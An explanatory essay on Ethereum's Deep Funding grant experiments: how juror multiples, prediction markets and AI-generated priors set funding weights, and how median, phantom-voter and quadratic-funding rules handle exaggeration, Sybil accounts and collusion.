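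Individual jurors' answers are better evidence that people struggle with multiples. Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, analysed the 407 comparisons and found no juror who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But some jurors gave inconsistent multiples. For example, a juror might say that A is worth 3 times B and B is worth 2 times C, which implies that A is worth 6 times C, but then say that A is worth only 2 times C.

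The multiples also varied so much that no set of weights could match them well. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin found the weights with the lowest squared error over the 374 comparisons. These weights still had an average squared error of 4.22 in natural logarithms, so they typically missed a juror's multiple by a factor of nearly eight.

Choosing a winner was easier when the options differed a lot. By March 2025, 60 pairs of core projects had exactly two votes each, and the two jurors agreed on the winner in 63 percent of them, only about two standard errors above the 50 percent expected by chance. The jurors agreed on 89 percent of 28 pairs of dependencies, which range from essential cryptography to minor utilities.

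Gasquez counted 321 different pairings in the 407 comparisons, and only one juror had judged 78.5 percent of those pairings. To see how much this mattered, Gasquez removed one juror at a time and refitted the weights with the contest's squared-error method, which gives extreme multiples the most influence. Leaving out the most influential juror's 17 comparisons, 4.2 percent of the data, changed the weights by 33.5 percent on average. Leaving out the next most influential juror's 23 comparisons changed them by only 5.5 percent.

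One juror valued Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum programs, at 999 times Remix, an online editor for them. Niemerg says that reconciling this comparison with the rest of the data led to Solidity receiving roughly 25 percent of all funding, which the juror could not have foreseen. Niemerg doesn't give Solidity's share without the comparison, so it's hard to tell how much difference it made. duemelin's fit, which used only part of the data, gave Solidity 10.5 percent. The 25 percent may also be the jury's fitted weight for Solidity rather than a payment, because the organisers paid out according to a model's predictions.

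Huber loss would have weakened the 999, but it can make the final split more unequal. Suppose seven jurors say that A is worth five times as much as B, and three say the opposite. Squared error gives a ratio of 1.9, because the three dissenters cancel out much of what the majority said. Huber loss with a cut-off of one doubling gives 3.7, because it treats the dissenters partly as outliers. This may help explain a complaint in Gasquez's notes, also titled *Deep Funding*. The pilot's Huber fit gave 30 percent to the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals, which jurors found unreasonable. In duemelin's squared-error fit, the same repository got 16.8 percent. The two fits may not have used the same comparisons, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole difference.

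### How GG24 divides the money

In GG24, a repository's share of the money depends on the price of its token in a prediction market. Each token eventually pays out the share that the jury's comparisons give its repository, so a trader who expects the jury to give a repository 4 percent can buy its token at 3 percent and profit if the guess is right. Buying pushes the price up, so the price reflects what traders expect the jury to decide.

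Two other kinds of market direct some of the money to dependencies. One estimates a repository's originality, meaning how much of its value comes from its own work, and the other divides the rest among its dependencies. In the organisers' example, go-ethereum, a program that runs the network, would receive $35,000 with a weight of 10 percent. If its originality were 80 percent, it would keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000.

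Yeung and colleagues argue that the market can be more accurate than the jury. A small jury makes noisy judgments, but traders who don't know who the jurors are can't anticipate their particular biases, so they do best by betting on each project's true value. A project that buys its own token to inflate its share should lose money to traders who bet against it.

This argument depends on active trading, but traders had placed only about $1,500 in trades when the organisers published their status report, while one extra percentage point of weight was worth $3,500 to a repository. Gasquez warns in the notes that projects might find it worthwhile to push up their own price at the last minute. As a final safeguard, Gitcoin allows the operators or evaluators to use their judgment and override the market if they suspect manipulation.

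A three-person committee also screens the jury's judgments. Anyone with an ENS name, a readable alias for an Ethereum account, can submit comparisons, but the committee accepts only those with strong written reasons. It could reject a careless 999, but also a sincere view that its members find odd. Two of the three members come from the Dev Tools Guild, which had projects in the trial. Of the trial's 45 repositories, 44 entered GG24 without further checks. The status report acknowledges that the committee "holds significant power" and invites suggestions for its design.

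The organisers considered dropping the multiple and asking only which repository is worth more. They kept it because they feared that the money would otherwise spread thinly and evenly, which would reward anyone who split a project into several repositories. If ten repositories each get a tenth of the money, a team that splits its repository into three would hold three of twelve equal shares, or 25 percent. With multiples, jurors can rate each piece at a third of the original. (Splitting can backfire too. Grow the Pie, an analytics site, keeps its code in three repositories, and none of them qualified by itself.)

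In the notes, Gasquez prefers simple choices to multiples and suggests fixing the shape of the distribution in advance, so that people only have to predict the ranking. Under Zipf's law, for example, the second-ranked project gets half as much as the first and the third a third as much. Among 98 repositories, the first would receive about $68,000 and the last about $700. This would avoid both inflated multiples and an even spread, but the designer would choose how unequal the result is before hearing from any juror.

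The round does not appear to have been settled, so there is no final result to show whether the market improved on the jury. The status report said the round would end with the next Gitcoin round, GG25. On 3 June 2026 the organisers released jury weights for 50 repositories, and that month they also released 171 comparisons covering 59 of the 98. The contest to predict the main weights closed on 19 June, when contestants were still waiting for the final ranking.

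The June release did show how easily contestants could game the provisional ranking. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant called Achankun describes reaching first place by copying the 50 published weights and giving the other 48 repositories almost no weight. The final ranking can still penalize this by using data that contestants haven't seen. But once the jury's weights are public, Yeung and colleagues' argument for the market doesn't hold, because a trader can copy the jury, errors included, instead of estimating a project's true value.

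The 39 repositories with no published comparisons are a bigger problem. Ash, another contestant, applied Huber loss to the 171 comparisons and reproduced the 50 published weights almost exactly. Ash had to guess the weights for the other 39, and submitted three versions that gave them a combined 18.9 to 24.5 percent of the money. In a $350,000 round, that is about $66,000 to $86,000.

Contestants also disagreed about repositories with only a few comparisons. The fit gave surprisingly large weights to Vyper, a programming language, and Viem, a code library. Ash treated these weights as new evidence, while the contestant wizofoz09 thought they were implausible and relied more on a prior.

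### Who sets the starting point?

AI models supplied most of the prior. The organisers used the trial's winning model to choose 80 of 201 candidate repositories, then removed 27 by hand because they were inactive or were apps rather than infrastructure. They added the 44 repositories from the trial and Deep Funding's own, for a total of 98. They then used the same model to set the market's opening weights.

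Niemerg had a language model compare the dependencies in pairs. The model had to argue for each side before choosing a winner and a multiple. The instructions suggested multiples of 2 to 5 for similar dependencies and up to 10,000 for extreme cases. Niemerg then used Huber loss to turn the answers into weights.

In a market, the opening price acts as the prior, and its strength depends on liquidity, the money that the organisers provide so that traders always have someone to trade with. The more liquidity, the more a trader must spend to move the price. The organisers acknowledge that too much liquidity keeps prices from changing and too little makes them swing wildly. With Laplace smoothing, everyone can see that the prior counts for two votes, but the organisers don't say how many jurors' judgments an opening weight counts for, so it's difficult to know how much the jury can change.

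A different prior, such as one that scores repositories by how many others depend on them, could have favoured different projects. A contestant who tested a measure of this kind found that it correlated slightly negatively with the jury's weights (−0.13). Jurors gave high weights to the programs that run Ethereum and to its specifications, although little other software depends on them directly. Some contestants started from the organisers' estimates. One entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* multiplied each of the supplied baseline weights by a factor chosen by hand.

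Jurors also saw AI estimates in Verdict, the app that Niemerg built for GG24, which shows them a suggested winner, a multiple and a short explanation. The suggestions are based on weights that Gasquez published, apparently derived from language models' comparisons. Niemerg instructed the model that wrote the suggestions to disagree with those weights less than 10 percent of the time. Verdict also summarises each project, and jurors praised this feature more than any other. But the model that wrote the summaries was given each project's rank and examples of how to match its language to a project's importance. A juror who ignored the suggested multiple could still infer the ranking from the summaries.

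The estimates also influence which repositories jurors judge. Jurors using Verdict pick the three most valuable repositories from a list sorted by estimated value. Verdict then adds seven random ones, which jurors can swap for others. One juror noticed that repositories near the top of the list got much more attention. The organisers want this, because most of the money goes to the top projects and accuracy matters most there. But as with statements on Polis, a repository whose initial estimate is too low is likely to get fewer of the judgments that could correct it.

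Niemerg gives practical reasons for using AI estimates. People couldn't have produced opening weights for thousands of dependencies. Sensible opening prices also reduce the losses of whoever funds the market and keep the results reasonable if few people take part. Niemerg calls the suggested multiple a "calibration anchor", meant to give jurors the reference point they lacked in the trial without telling them what to think.

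Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, can reduce inflated multiples, but it also makes the answers less informative. Suppose a juror thinks A is worth 8 times as much as B, sees a suggestion of 2, and answers 4. If the market also opened at 2, the prior has counted twice, once in the price and once in the juror's answer. Traders who see the 4 can't tell that the juror's own view was 8.

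### How far did the suggestions move people?

Most of the evidence on anchoring comes from maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. Verdict shows them a table of their dependencies with the AI's weights already filled in, and they correct what they think is wrong. Niemerg says they typically change 4 to 7 entries in lists that can have 70.

The contest covered dependencies for 83 repositories, but the organisers released maintainers' weights for only three. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, reports a gap of 1.037 between the AI's weights and the released ones. The gap counts each moved dollar twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. If 1.037 is the total for all three repositories, as seems likely, maintainers moved an average of about 17 percent of each repository's money from where the AI had put it. Another entrant trained a model to predict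 the released weights from 45 inputs, and a dependency's rank in the AI's table accounted for 60 percent of the model's predictive power.

We would expect the same pattern if the AI's estimates were simply good. Several maintainers told Niemerg that the AI had found their three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. The trial offers cleaner evidence because its jurors saw no suggestions. Gasquez had nine language models make 612 comparisons of the trial's repositories, and the resulting weights led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the jury's data. So language models can at least roughly predict a jury they haven't influenced. Ash found that in GG24 they often identified why a project mattered but gave it a badly wrong weight.

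The maintainers also changed some of the weights they were shown. In the table for Prysm, a program that helps run the network, three dependencies each have exactly 20 percent and the next has 10, which suggests that somebody typed those numbers in. The long tail of tiny weights is more likely to be the AI's, since few people would bother to correct dozens of entries worth a fraction of a percent each.

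The organisers could measure anchoring simply by recording each juror's answer before showing the suggestion, then letting the juror revise it. They could still use the original, independent answers to set the weights. A stronger test would randomly show some jurors a suggestion of 3 and others a suggestion of 12 for the same pair. These are two doublings apart, so if the average answers ended up one doubling apart, jurors would be moving half as far as the suggestion. Jurors' multiples vary so much that reliably detecting a shift of one doubling would take about 280 comparisons, assuming the same spread as in the trial. GG24 jurors had made only about 200 comparisons between the main repositories by the time of the status report. Misleading suggestions would also be unfair if the answers decided real grants, so the organisers would have to leave those answers out of the payout.

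Another test could show whether the jury and the market add anything to the AI's estimates. A new group of jurors would compare pairs of repositories without seeing any suggestions. The organisers could then check whether the AI's opening weights, a direct fit to the earlier comparisons, or the market's final prices best predict the new answers. If the opening weights did as well as the others, the jury and the market would have added little. In the notes, Gasquez asks for tests that Deep Funding could fail, and points out that nobody currently checks how good the weights are once the organisers have set them.

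Another question in the notes is why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects directly according to the comparisons. One reason is that 39 repositories have no published comparisons, but a published formula could cover them too, by starting from the AI's weights and giving that prior a stated strength. The market would then be worth running only if it added knowledge that the formula lacks. In the trial, the organisers put about $44,000 into the market and got about $38,000 back, and they regard the $6,000 difference as the cost of the information. That could be good value, but only if the market's final weights are better than its opening ones.

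More comparisons would help under any formula, but Niemerg found them hard to get. Only about 20 people completed the whole Verdict process, even though Buterin shared the announcement. Niemerg now recommends funding a repository only if somebody associated with it has served as a juror. This would bring in people who know the code well, but they would be judging projects that compete with their own for the same $350,000, so they would have a financial reason to write 999 whatever they thought of projects like Solidity or Remix.

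## When does exaggeration pay, and which rules remove the gain?

A juror whose own project competes for funding has a reason to write 999 only if a bigger number gets the project more money. This happens under the mean. There are proofs that some other rules prevent it, but the proofs hold only for people with certain kinds of preferences.

The usual assumption is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal result and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, someone who wants a project to get 60 percent of a budget prefers 50 percent to 40, and 70 to 80.

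### Why the mean rewards exaggeration

Under the mean, a change in one person's report always moves the result in the same direction, by the size of the change divided by the number of people. Anyone who finds the result too low can therefore raise it by reporting more, unless they are already at the top of the scale. If there are n people and the others' reports average a, someone whose ideal is p gets exactly p by reporting

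np − (n − 1)a

In the earlier example, four people wanted to give a project 40 percent and a fifth wanted 60. By the formula, the fifth person's best report is 5 × 60 − 4 × 40, or 140. A report can't exceed 100, so the best available lie is 100.

Using the median removes the gain from exaggeration. If someone's ideal lies above the median, their report is already in the upper half, so raising it leaves the median unchanged. Lowering it either changes nothing or pulls the median further from their ideal. The same argument applies in reverse to anyone below the median, and a person whose ideal is the median already has the result they want. This holds whatever the others report, so nobody has to guess what those reports will be.

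A cap on reports reduces how much a person can gain by lying but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. The table shows the result the fifth person gets by reporting honestly and the best result they could get with any report, when the other four report 40. It includes Huber loss, under which a report's influence grows with its distance from the result only up to a cut-off.

| Rule | Fifth person wants 60: honest, then best lie | Fifth person wants 45: honest, then best lie |
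|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44, then 52 | 41, then 45 |
| Mean, with no report above 70 | 44, then 46 | 41, then 45 |
| Huber loss, cut-off of 10 points | 42.5, then 42.5 | 41, then 42.5 |
| Median | 40, then 40 | 40, then 40 |

A cap of 60 would stop the person who wants 60 from gaining by exaggerating, but it would also prevent anyone who honestly wants 80 from registering that preference. Huber loss also stops the person who wants 60 from gaining, because an honest 60 already lies beyond the cut-off and pulls on the result as hard as any report can. The person who wants 45 can still gain by exaggerating. Exaggeration helps wherever a report pulls harder from further away. Under the median, every report pulls equally hard from any distance, so exaggerating gains nothing.

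Dropping the highest and lowest reports, as many judging panels do, doesn't remove the gain either. Suppose the reports are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the middle three average 40. If the person at 50 reports 100, the rule discards the 100 but now keeps the 60, and the average rises to 43.3.

### Imaginary voters for a median

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out every rule that removes the gain when people with single-peaked preferences each report one number. In the version that *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* uses, the rule must treat all voters alike, and a small change in a report must never make the result jump. Moulin's theorem says that such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it has the form

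result = median(p₁, …, pₙ, α₀, …, αₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the n reports, and α₀ to αₙ are n + 1 phantom votes, imaginary reports that the designer fixes in advance. These rules are strategyproof because the phantoms stay fixed whatever people report, so the argument about the ordinary median still applies. The theorem also says that no other rule meets its conditions, which is harder to prove. Roughly, a strategyproof rule can respond only to which side of the result a report is on, not to how far away it is. The rule is therefore determined by what it returns when k people report 100 and the rest report 0, for each k from 0 to n, and those n + 1 results are the phantoms.

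The result depends heavily on where the designer puts the phantoms. With five voters there are six phantoms. If all six are at 50, they outnumber the voters and the result is always 50. If three are at 0 and three at 100, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median of the votes.

Suppose three voters want 0 and two want 100. The ordinary median is 0. Adding phantoms at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 gives eleven values, which in order are 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100. The new median is the sixth value, 40, which is also the mean of the five voters' preferences. No voter can gain by lying, because those at 100 can't report more and could only lower the result by reporting less, while those at 0 could only raise it by reporting more.

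We can also state this rule without phantoms. The result is the highest percentage x for which at least x percent of voters asked for x or more. In the example, 40 percent of voters asked for at least 40 percent.

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* proves that when each voter wants all the money for one of two options, only evenly spaced phantoms divide it in proportion to support. It also cites a proof that no other placement stays closer to the mean in the worst case. The result can still be far from the mean. If half of the voters want 50 percent for a project and half want nothing, the mean is 25 percent, but the phantom rule gives 50 percent.

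The mean would also give 50 if everyone exaggerated as much as they could, with half reporting 100 and half reporting 0. The match follows from a result in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) about votes in which no group could do better by changing its reports together. With five voters and the plain mean, the outcome of such a vote always equals the median of the voters' true ideals and phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80. (Phantoms at 0 and 100 would cancel out.) The evenly spaced rule therefore takes honest reports and gives the outcome that skilful liars would reach under the mean. People who answer honestly lose nothing to those who don't, and the reports remain usable as a record of what people want.

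A phantom rule adds imaginary reports to the real ones and takes the median, much as Laplace smoothing adds two imaginary votes, called pseudo-counts, and takes the mean. The imaginary votes act as a prior in both cases. Laplace's two pseudo-counts matter less with each real vote, but the number of evenly spaced phantoms grows with the number of voters, so their influence doesn't fade.

A designer who wants the prior to fade as voters are added can, with an odd number of voters, put two phantoms at 50 and split the rest equally between 0 and 100. The result is then 50 with one voter at 100, and 100 with three voters at 100. Averaging the same votes with two imaginary votes at 50 would give 67 and then 80, so the median moves away from the prior more abruptly. The penalised median designed for Tournesol, the video-rating site, moves more gradually. With five voters and an influence limit of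 1, it returns the median of the five ratings and phantoms at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Because it is also a phantom rule, a voter who cares only about one video's score can't gain by exaggerating.

### Budgets with three or more headings

With only two headings, one number describes the whole budget. With three or more, each heading has its own median, and the medians may not add up to the budget. Puppe and Rollmann give an example with three voters and three headings, in which each voter splits the money equally between a different pair. Every heading's median is 50 percent, so the medians add up to 150 percent of the budget.

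Scaling the medians so that they add up to the total gives voters a reason to lie again. In another of their examples, five voters want to divide 100 units as (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, so scaling turns them into 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If the first voter instead asks for (35, 35, 30), the medians become 10, 10 and 30. These add up to 50, so scaling doubles them to 20, 20 and 60, which is exactly the division that voter wanted.

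*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* solves this with moving phantoms. All the phantoms start at 0, where every median is 0 as well. They then rise, in the same way under every heading, until the medians add up to the full budget. In its independent markets rule the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. Here is its example with three voters, and therefore four phantoms:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Total |
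|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Voter 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Voter 3 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Separate medians | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Mean | 46.7 | 33.3 | 20 | 100 |

The phantoms stop at 0, 20, 40 and 60, and the projects receive 40, 40 and 20.

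The reports decide where the phantoms stop, but a voter cannot gain by lying to move them if voters judge a budget by its total distance from their ideal, adding up the gaps under all the headings. To see why, suppose a voter lies and the phantoms stay put at first. Under each heading, the lie either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from the voter's ideal. Call the total increase in distance D. The medians may no longer add up to the budget, so the phantoms move to correct this. The correction shifts the medians by at most D in total, so at best it cancels the increase.

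The rule's name comes from another way of reaching the same result. Each voter gets one credit per project, to spend only on that project, and the projects share the budget in proportion to the credits spent on them. Voters do best by spending a full credit on each project they think is getting too little and nothing on those getting too much. In the example, voter 1 spends credits on projects 2 and 3, voter 2 on projects 1 and 2, and voter 3 only on project 1. The totals are 2, 2 and 1, so the projects again get 40, 40 and 20.

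Keeping the credits separate is essential. An older market rule gives each voter a single budget to spend across all the projects. If the only voters are 1 and 2, this rule divides the money equally among the three projects. But if voter 1 claims to want everything for project 3, the result changes to 25, 25 and 50, and that voter's total distance falls from 67 points to 50.

Phantoms can also rise one at a time, each reaching the top before the next one starts. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025), which studies budgets in whole units, describes both movements. The one-at-a-time version is the utilitarian rule, which minimises the voters' combined distance from the result. It gives the three projects 45, 45 and 10, for a combined distance of 200 points, compared with 220 under independent markets.

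But the utilitarian rule heavily favours majorities. If 100 families want all the money for one school and 99 want it all for another, the utilitarian rule gives everything to the first school, while the independent markets rule splits the money almost evenly.

### What each rule gives up

The independent markets rule can give a result that is not Pareto optimal, meaning that some alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose one voter wants (80, 20, 0) and another wants (80, 0, 20). The rule gives (60, 20, 20), although both voters wanted 80 for the first project and both would prefer (80, 10, 10).

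Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Settling the Score*, tested eight rules against ten such properties. The table covers four of the rules and six of the properties, for any number of voters and projects:

| Property | Mean | Medians scaled to fit | Utilitarian rule | Independent markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains by misreporting | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The result is Pareto optimal | No | No | Yes | No |
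| If all voters name the same share for a project, it gets that share | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| If each voter wants only one project, support determines the shares | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A project's share depends only on the reports about that project | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nobody does better by staying away | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The mean has eight of the ten properties, the utilitarian rule seven, independent markets five and the scaled median one. This count weights every property equally, which few designers would accept. A stronger argument for the mean is Elkind and colleagues' proof that, with three or more projects, it is the only rule that treats voters alike, gives a project the share everyone agrees on, and sets each project's share from the reports about that project alone. The mean is not strategyproof, so every strategyproof rule must lack at least one of these three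 properties.

One argument is that strategyproofness matters less in large groups, such as conference attendees voting on the timetable, than in a family or a small organisation, because few people in a large group can predict how the others will vote. This has some force for a single vote. But when the votes are averaged, a person needs to know only whether the result is likely to be too high or too low for them, and one earlier result is often enough to show that.

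No rule is likely to avoid every trade-off. Elkind and colleagues cite a proof that, if people judge a budget by its total distance from their ideal, no rule can be strategyproof, Pareto optimal and proportional when each voter wants to fund only one project. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, settled an open question by finding strategyproof rules outside the moving-phantom family. They also proved that the known worst-case limits on fairness still apply to rules that treat all voters equally, treat all projects equally and respond continuously to changes in votes.

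### Where the proofs stop

If preferences aren't single-peaked, a voter can gain by lying even under the ordinary median. Suppose a town will spend the median of five proposals on a bridge that costs 60. The proposals are 0, 20, 40, 60 and 60, so the town spends 40 and gets no bridge. A voter who proposed 60 may think any spending short of 60 is wasted. If that voter proposes 0 instead, the median falls to 20, and the town wastes half as much.

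The proof for moving phantoms assumes more than single-peaked preferences. It also assumes that voters mind a misplaced unit of money equally, whichever project it affects. In the example with three projects, voter 2 wants (50, 50, 0) and gets (40, 40, 20). If voter 2 claims to want everything for project 1, the independent markets rule gives (50, 25, 25). The total distance from voter 2's ideal rises from 40 points to 50, so the lie backfires by the proof's measure. But project 1 now gets the full 50, so a voter who minds a gap there more than twice as much as a gap elsewhere is better off. This is probably true of most voters who care strongly about one thing.

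Groups can also gain by lying together when there are three or more headings. Phantom medians prevent this when everyone reports a single number, because people on the same side of the result can only push it further from what they want, and people on opposite sides want to move it in opposite directions. With three headings, the two voters who got (60, 20, 20) can both report (80, 10, 10), and independent markets will return that division, which both prefer. Nobody else loses in this example, but it shows that the rule only stops individuals from gaining by lying alone.

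No voting rule of this kind protects against one person voting several times. Conitzer and colleagues warn that the median is quite vulnerable to this. With three voters at 0 and two at 100, one of the voters at 100 can move the ordinary median from 0 to 100 by adding two accounts. With evenly spaced phantoms, the same two accounts raise the result only from 40 to 57, as they would with the mean. Matching funds are open to a more expensive form of the same attack.

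### Mean and median in the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann's budget experiment in Karlsruhe compared the mean with the scaled median. Under the mean, 6 percent of votes were honest. When participants knew only their own ideals and saw the result of each round, the share of honest votes fell from 21 percent in the first round to 2 percent in the fifth. They learned to exaggerate without learning what the others wanted, which weakens the case for relying on voters' ignorance of each other's preferences to keep them honest when a group votes repeatedly.

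Under the scaled median only 19 percent of votes were honest, but most of the lies did not hurt the liar, so the low rate is not strong evidence against the theory. Someone well above the median can report almost any higher number without changing the median, and about 60 percent of votes gave the voter the best available result if everyone else was honest. When participants knew one another's ideals, those in the deciding position voted honestly 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the rest. A few said they had "tried to irritate the others". The voter who wanted (20, 20, 60) could have gained by lying, but nobody found the lie that would have worked.

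So a rule can remove the gain from lying without producing honest reports. Anyone reusing the reports, for instance as training data, can't assume they are honest just because they were aggregated with a median.

Participants earned 18 percent more per round under the scaled median (39.3 units against 33.3), partly because the payment formula favoured any rule that often gives one person exactly what they want. It paid 200 units when the result matched a participant's ideal exactly and about 42 when it was 20 points away in total. Measured by distance from participants' ideals, the median's advantage was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

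Louis and colleagues ran a simpler test with 135 students in Cyprus. Groups of five voted on a number from 1 to 100, and each student earned more the closer the result was to their own ideal. The result was the mean of the votes for a third of the students, the mean without the highest and lowest votes for another third, and the median for the rest. Students knew one another's ideals, could watch the votes change during each round, and played about 80 rounds.

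| Average gap, in points | Mean | Highest and lowest dropped | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a vote and the voter's ideal | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, for the voter with the middle ideal | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Between the result and the one honest votes would give | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Between the result and the group's average ideal | 8.5 | 8.2 | 11.2 |

Dropping the extremes barely made votes more honest. The median helped a great deal, especially for the voter whose report decides the result. However, the last row shows that the mean, even after all the exaggeration, came closer than the median to the average of what people truly wanted. A designer who wants that average, and has no other use for the reports, could reasonably keep the mean and accept the exaggeration. The researchers chose sets of ideals for which the rules should give different results, so the gaps would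 probably be smaller in most real groups. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the study, again found that voters went to extremes at every level of trimming short of the median.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favorable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores in freeski halfpipe, where judges score each run out of 100. Until 2018, the result was the mean of five scores. From the 2018/19 season, panels had six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.37 points more than the rest of the panel gave the same run. Afterwards the gap was 0.13 points, about two thirds smaller.

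The fall wasn't statistically significant across all the data. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the larger panels could explain a reduction of at most 20 percent. Another possible cause is software that, from about a year after the change, alerted the head judge to scores far from the others.

If trimming did make the judges fairer, fear of embarrassment is a more likely reason than the arithmetic of trimming, because the published results cross out every discarded score. Judges are supposed to estimate the quality of a run, so a judge whose scores are often crossed out looks biased or incompetent. The students in Cyprus were settling a conflict of interest, where nobody thinks less of a voter for wanting a high number. Deep Funding's jurors are in between, since they are meant to judge value but may have money at stake.

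### Minorities and strong feelings

People often object that the median can leave a large minority with nothing, as in the town where 40 percent of families wanted a different kind of school. The usual reply, made by Galton and also by Dietrich and List, is that a majority would consider any other figure too high or too low. That is a good argument for choosing an office temperature, where any result applies to everyone. It is weaker for money that people could divide, because the same majority can win every time.

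Evenly spaced phantoms meet the objection better. With two options, any group of x percent of voters can secure up to x percent of the budget for the option it prefers, whatever the others report. The 40 percent in the town would get 40 percent of the school money. But the majority defence no longer applies, since 60 percent of families consider that amount too high. The rule can also fund small requests in full. If 10 percent of voters want a tenth of the budget for a project and everyone else wants to give it nothing, the project gets the full tenth, whereas the mean would give it 1 percent.

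Phantoms protect groups according to their size, though, and the dialysis patient needs a rule that accounts for strength of feeling. The ordinary median of the five stakeholders' budget shares gives the clinic 75 percent. Adding evenly spaced phantoms lowers this to 66.7 percent, because the rule then gives more weight to the people who want money for the park. Under either rule, the clinic's share would be the same if the patient had reported 81 percent instead of 99.9.

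Moulin's theorem explains why no better placement of the phantoms would help. If a rule gave the clinic more because the patient reported 99.9 instead of 81, everyone who wanted more for the clinic would have a reason to report 99.9 too. When people give up nothing by reporting a higher number, a rule can't both respond to strong feelings and remove the gain from faking them. To let the patient's 999 count for more than a 5, a designer has to make people give something up to report the larger number.

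## What do caps and discounts do in quadratic funding?

In quadratic funding, people report their preferences by donating, so a stronger report costs more. A sponsor adds matching money to the donations, and the match depends on how many people give and how much they give. A donor who gives four times as much gets only twice the weight. The dialysis patient could outweigh a neighbour with a mild preference for the park, but only by donating more.

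### Where the formula comes from

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed quadratic funding for projects such as free software, which benefit many people whether or not they have paid. People who consider only their own benefit give too little to such projects. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Suppose a project with F dollars of funding gives each of 100 people a benefit worth 2√F dollars. One more dollar of funding is then worth about 1/√F dollars to each of them. If the project receives only what people donate, giving stops at a total of $1, because beyond that a donor pays a dollar and gets back less than a dollar's worth of benefit. But the next dollar would bring the group about $83 in benefits. Funding is at its best level when an extra dollar is worth exactly a dollar to the whole group, which happens when 100/√F = 1, so F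 is $10,000.

Quadratic funding pays each project the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Let S be the sum of the square roots. For each extra dollar that person i gives, F rises by S/√cᵢ dollars. If Vᵢ′ is what one more dollar of funding is worth to person i, that person keeps giving until Vᵢ′ × S/√cᵢ = 1, or

Vᵢ′ = √cᵢ / S

The right-hand side is person i's share of S, and these shares add up to 1. So the values donors place on an extra dollar of funding also add up to 1, which is the condition for the best amount. In the example, each person gives $1, S is 100 and the project receives $10,000. An extra dollar from any donor would add about $100 in funding, which is worth $1 to that donor.

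Buterin and colleagues also show why the formula uses squares and square roots. Suppose total funding is g(H), where H is the sum of some function h(c) of the donations. For the argument about shares to work, an extra dollar from someone who has given c must raise funding by H/h(c):

g′(H) × h′(c) = H / h(c)

Since g′ can depend only on H, and h′ only on c, g′ must be proportional to H and h′ to 1/h(c). This makes g a square and h a square root.

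The proof assumes that donors are selfish and act alone, and that each extra dollar of funding helps them less than the one before. It treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, assuming that society has already dealt with unfair differences in wealth. It also assumes that the sponsor can verify that each donor is a separate person and will pay whatever match the formula requires, and that donors ignore the cost of the match.

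### One person with a hundred accounts

When 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. When one person gives $100, the project receives (√100)², or $100, so the sponsor adds nothing. But if that person splits the $100 among 100 false accounts, the formula again gives $10,000. Someone who does this for their own project makes a $9,900 profit. Sybil attacks like this one work against any rule that gives less weight to each extra dollar from the same account.

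*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates the cost of such attacks in blockchain organisations that allocate votes by token holdings. Under quadratic voting, where voting power grows with the square root of a person's holdings, an attacker with enough wallets could match the honest vote at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, for $74,900, about 1/4,000 of the cost under ordinary token voting. In a single wallet, the same money would have bought less than half a percent of the votes needed. Quadratic rules are meant to limit the power of the rich, but without identity checks they make it much cheaper for a rich attacker to buy votes.

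Real people can also collude, though it is harder for them. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each put $1,000 into a sham project, under a scheme that pays a tenth of the full amount. The project receives $1 million, and each member takes out $10,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing would save $1,000 and lose only about $200 of that payout. A cartel therefore has to watch its members and punish defectors. Someone with 100 false accounts has no one to watch or punish, which is why Buterin and colleagues say that quadratic funding can't get started unless fraud is controlled.

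### What a fixed pool changes

No sponsor can offer an unlimited match. Buterin and colleagues suggest that projects keep their donations and receive only a fraction q of the full match, with q low enough to fit the budget. People also give less in response. If q is one tenth, each of the 100 people in the first example would give about 11 cents, and the project would end up with $119, compared with $1 without a match and $10,000 with the full match.

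The scheme still divides the money sensibly between projects. An extra dollar for any project with many donors is worth about 1/q dollars to those donors, so moving money between such projects would gain almost nothing.

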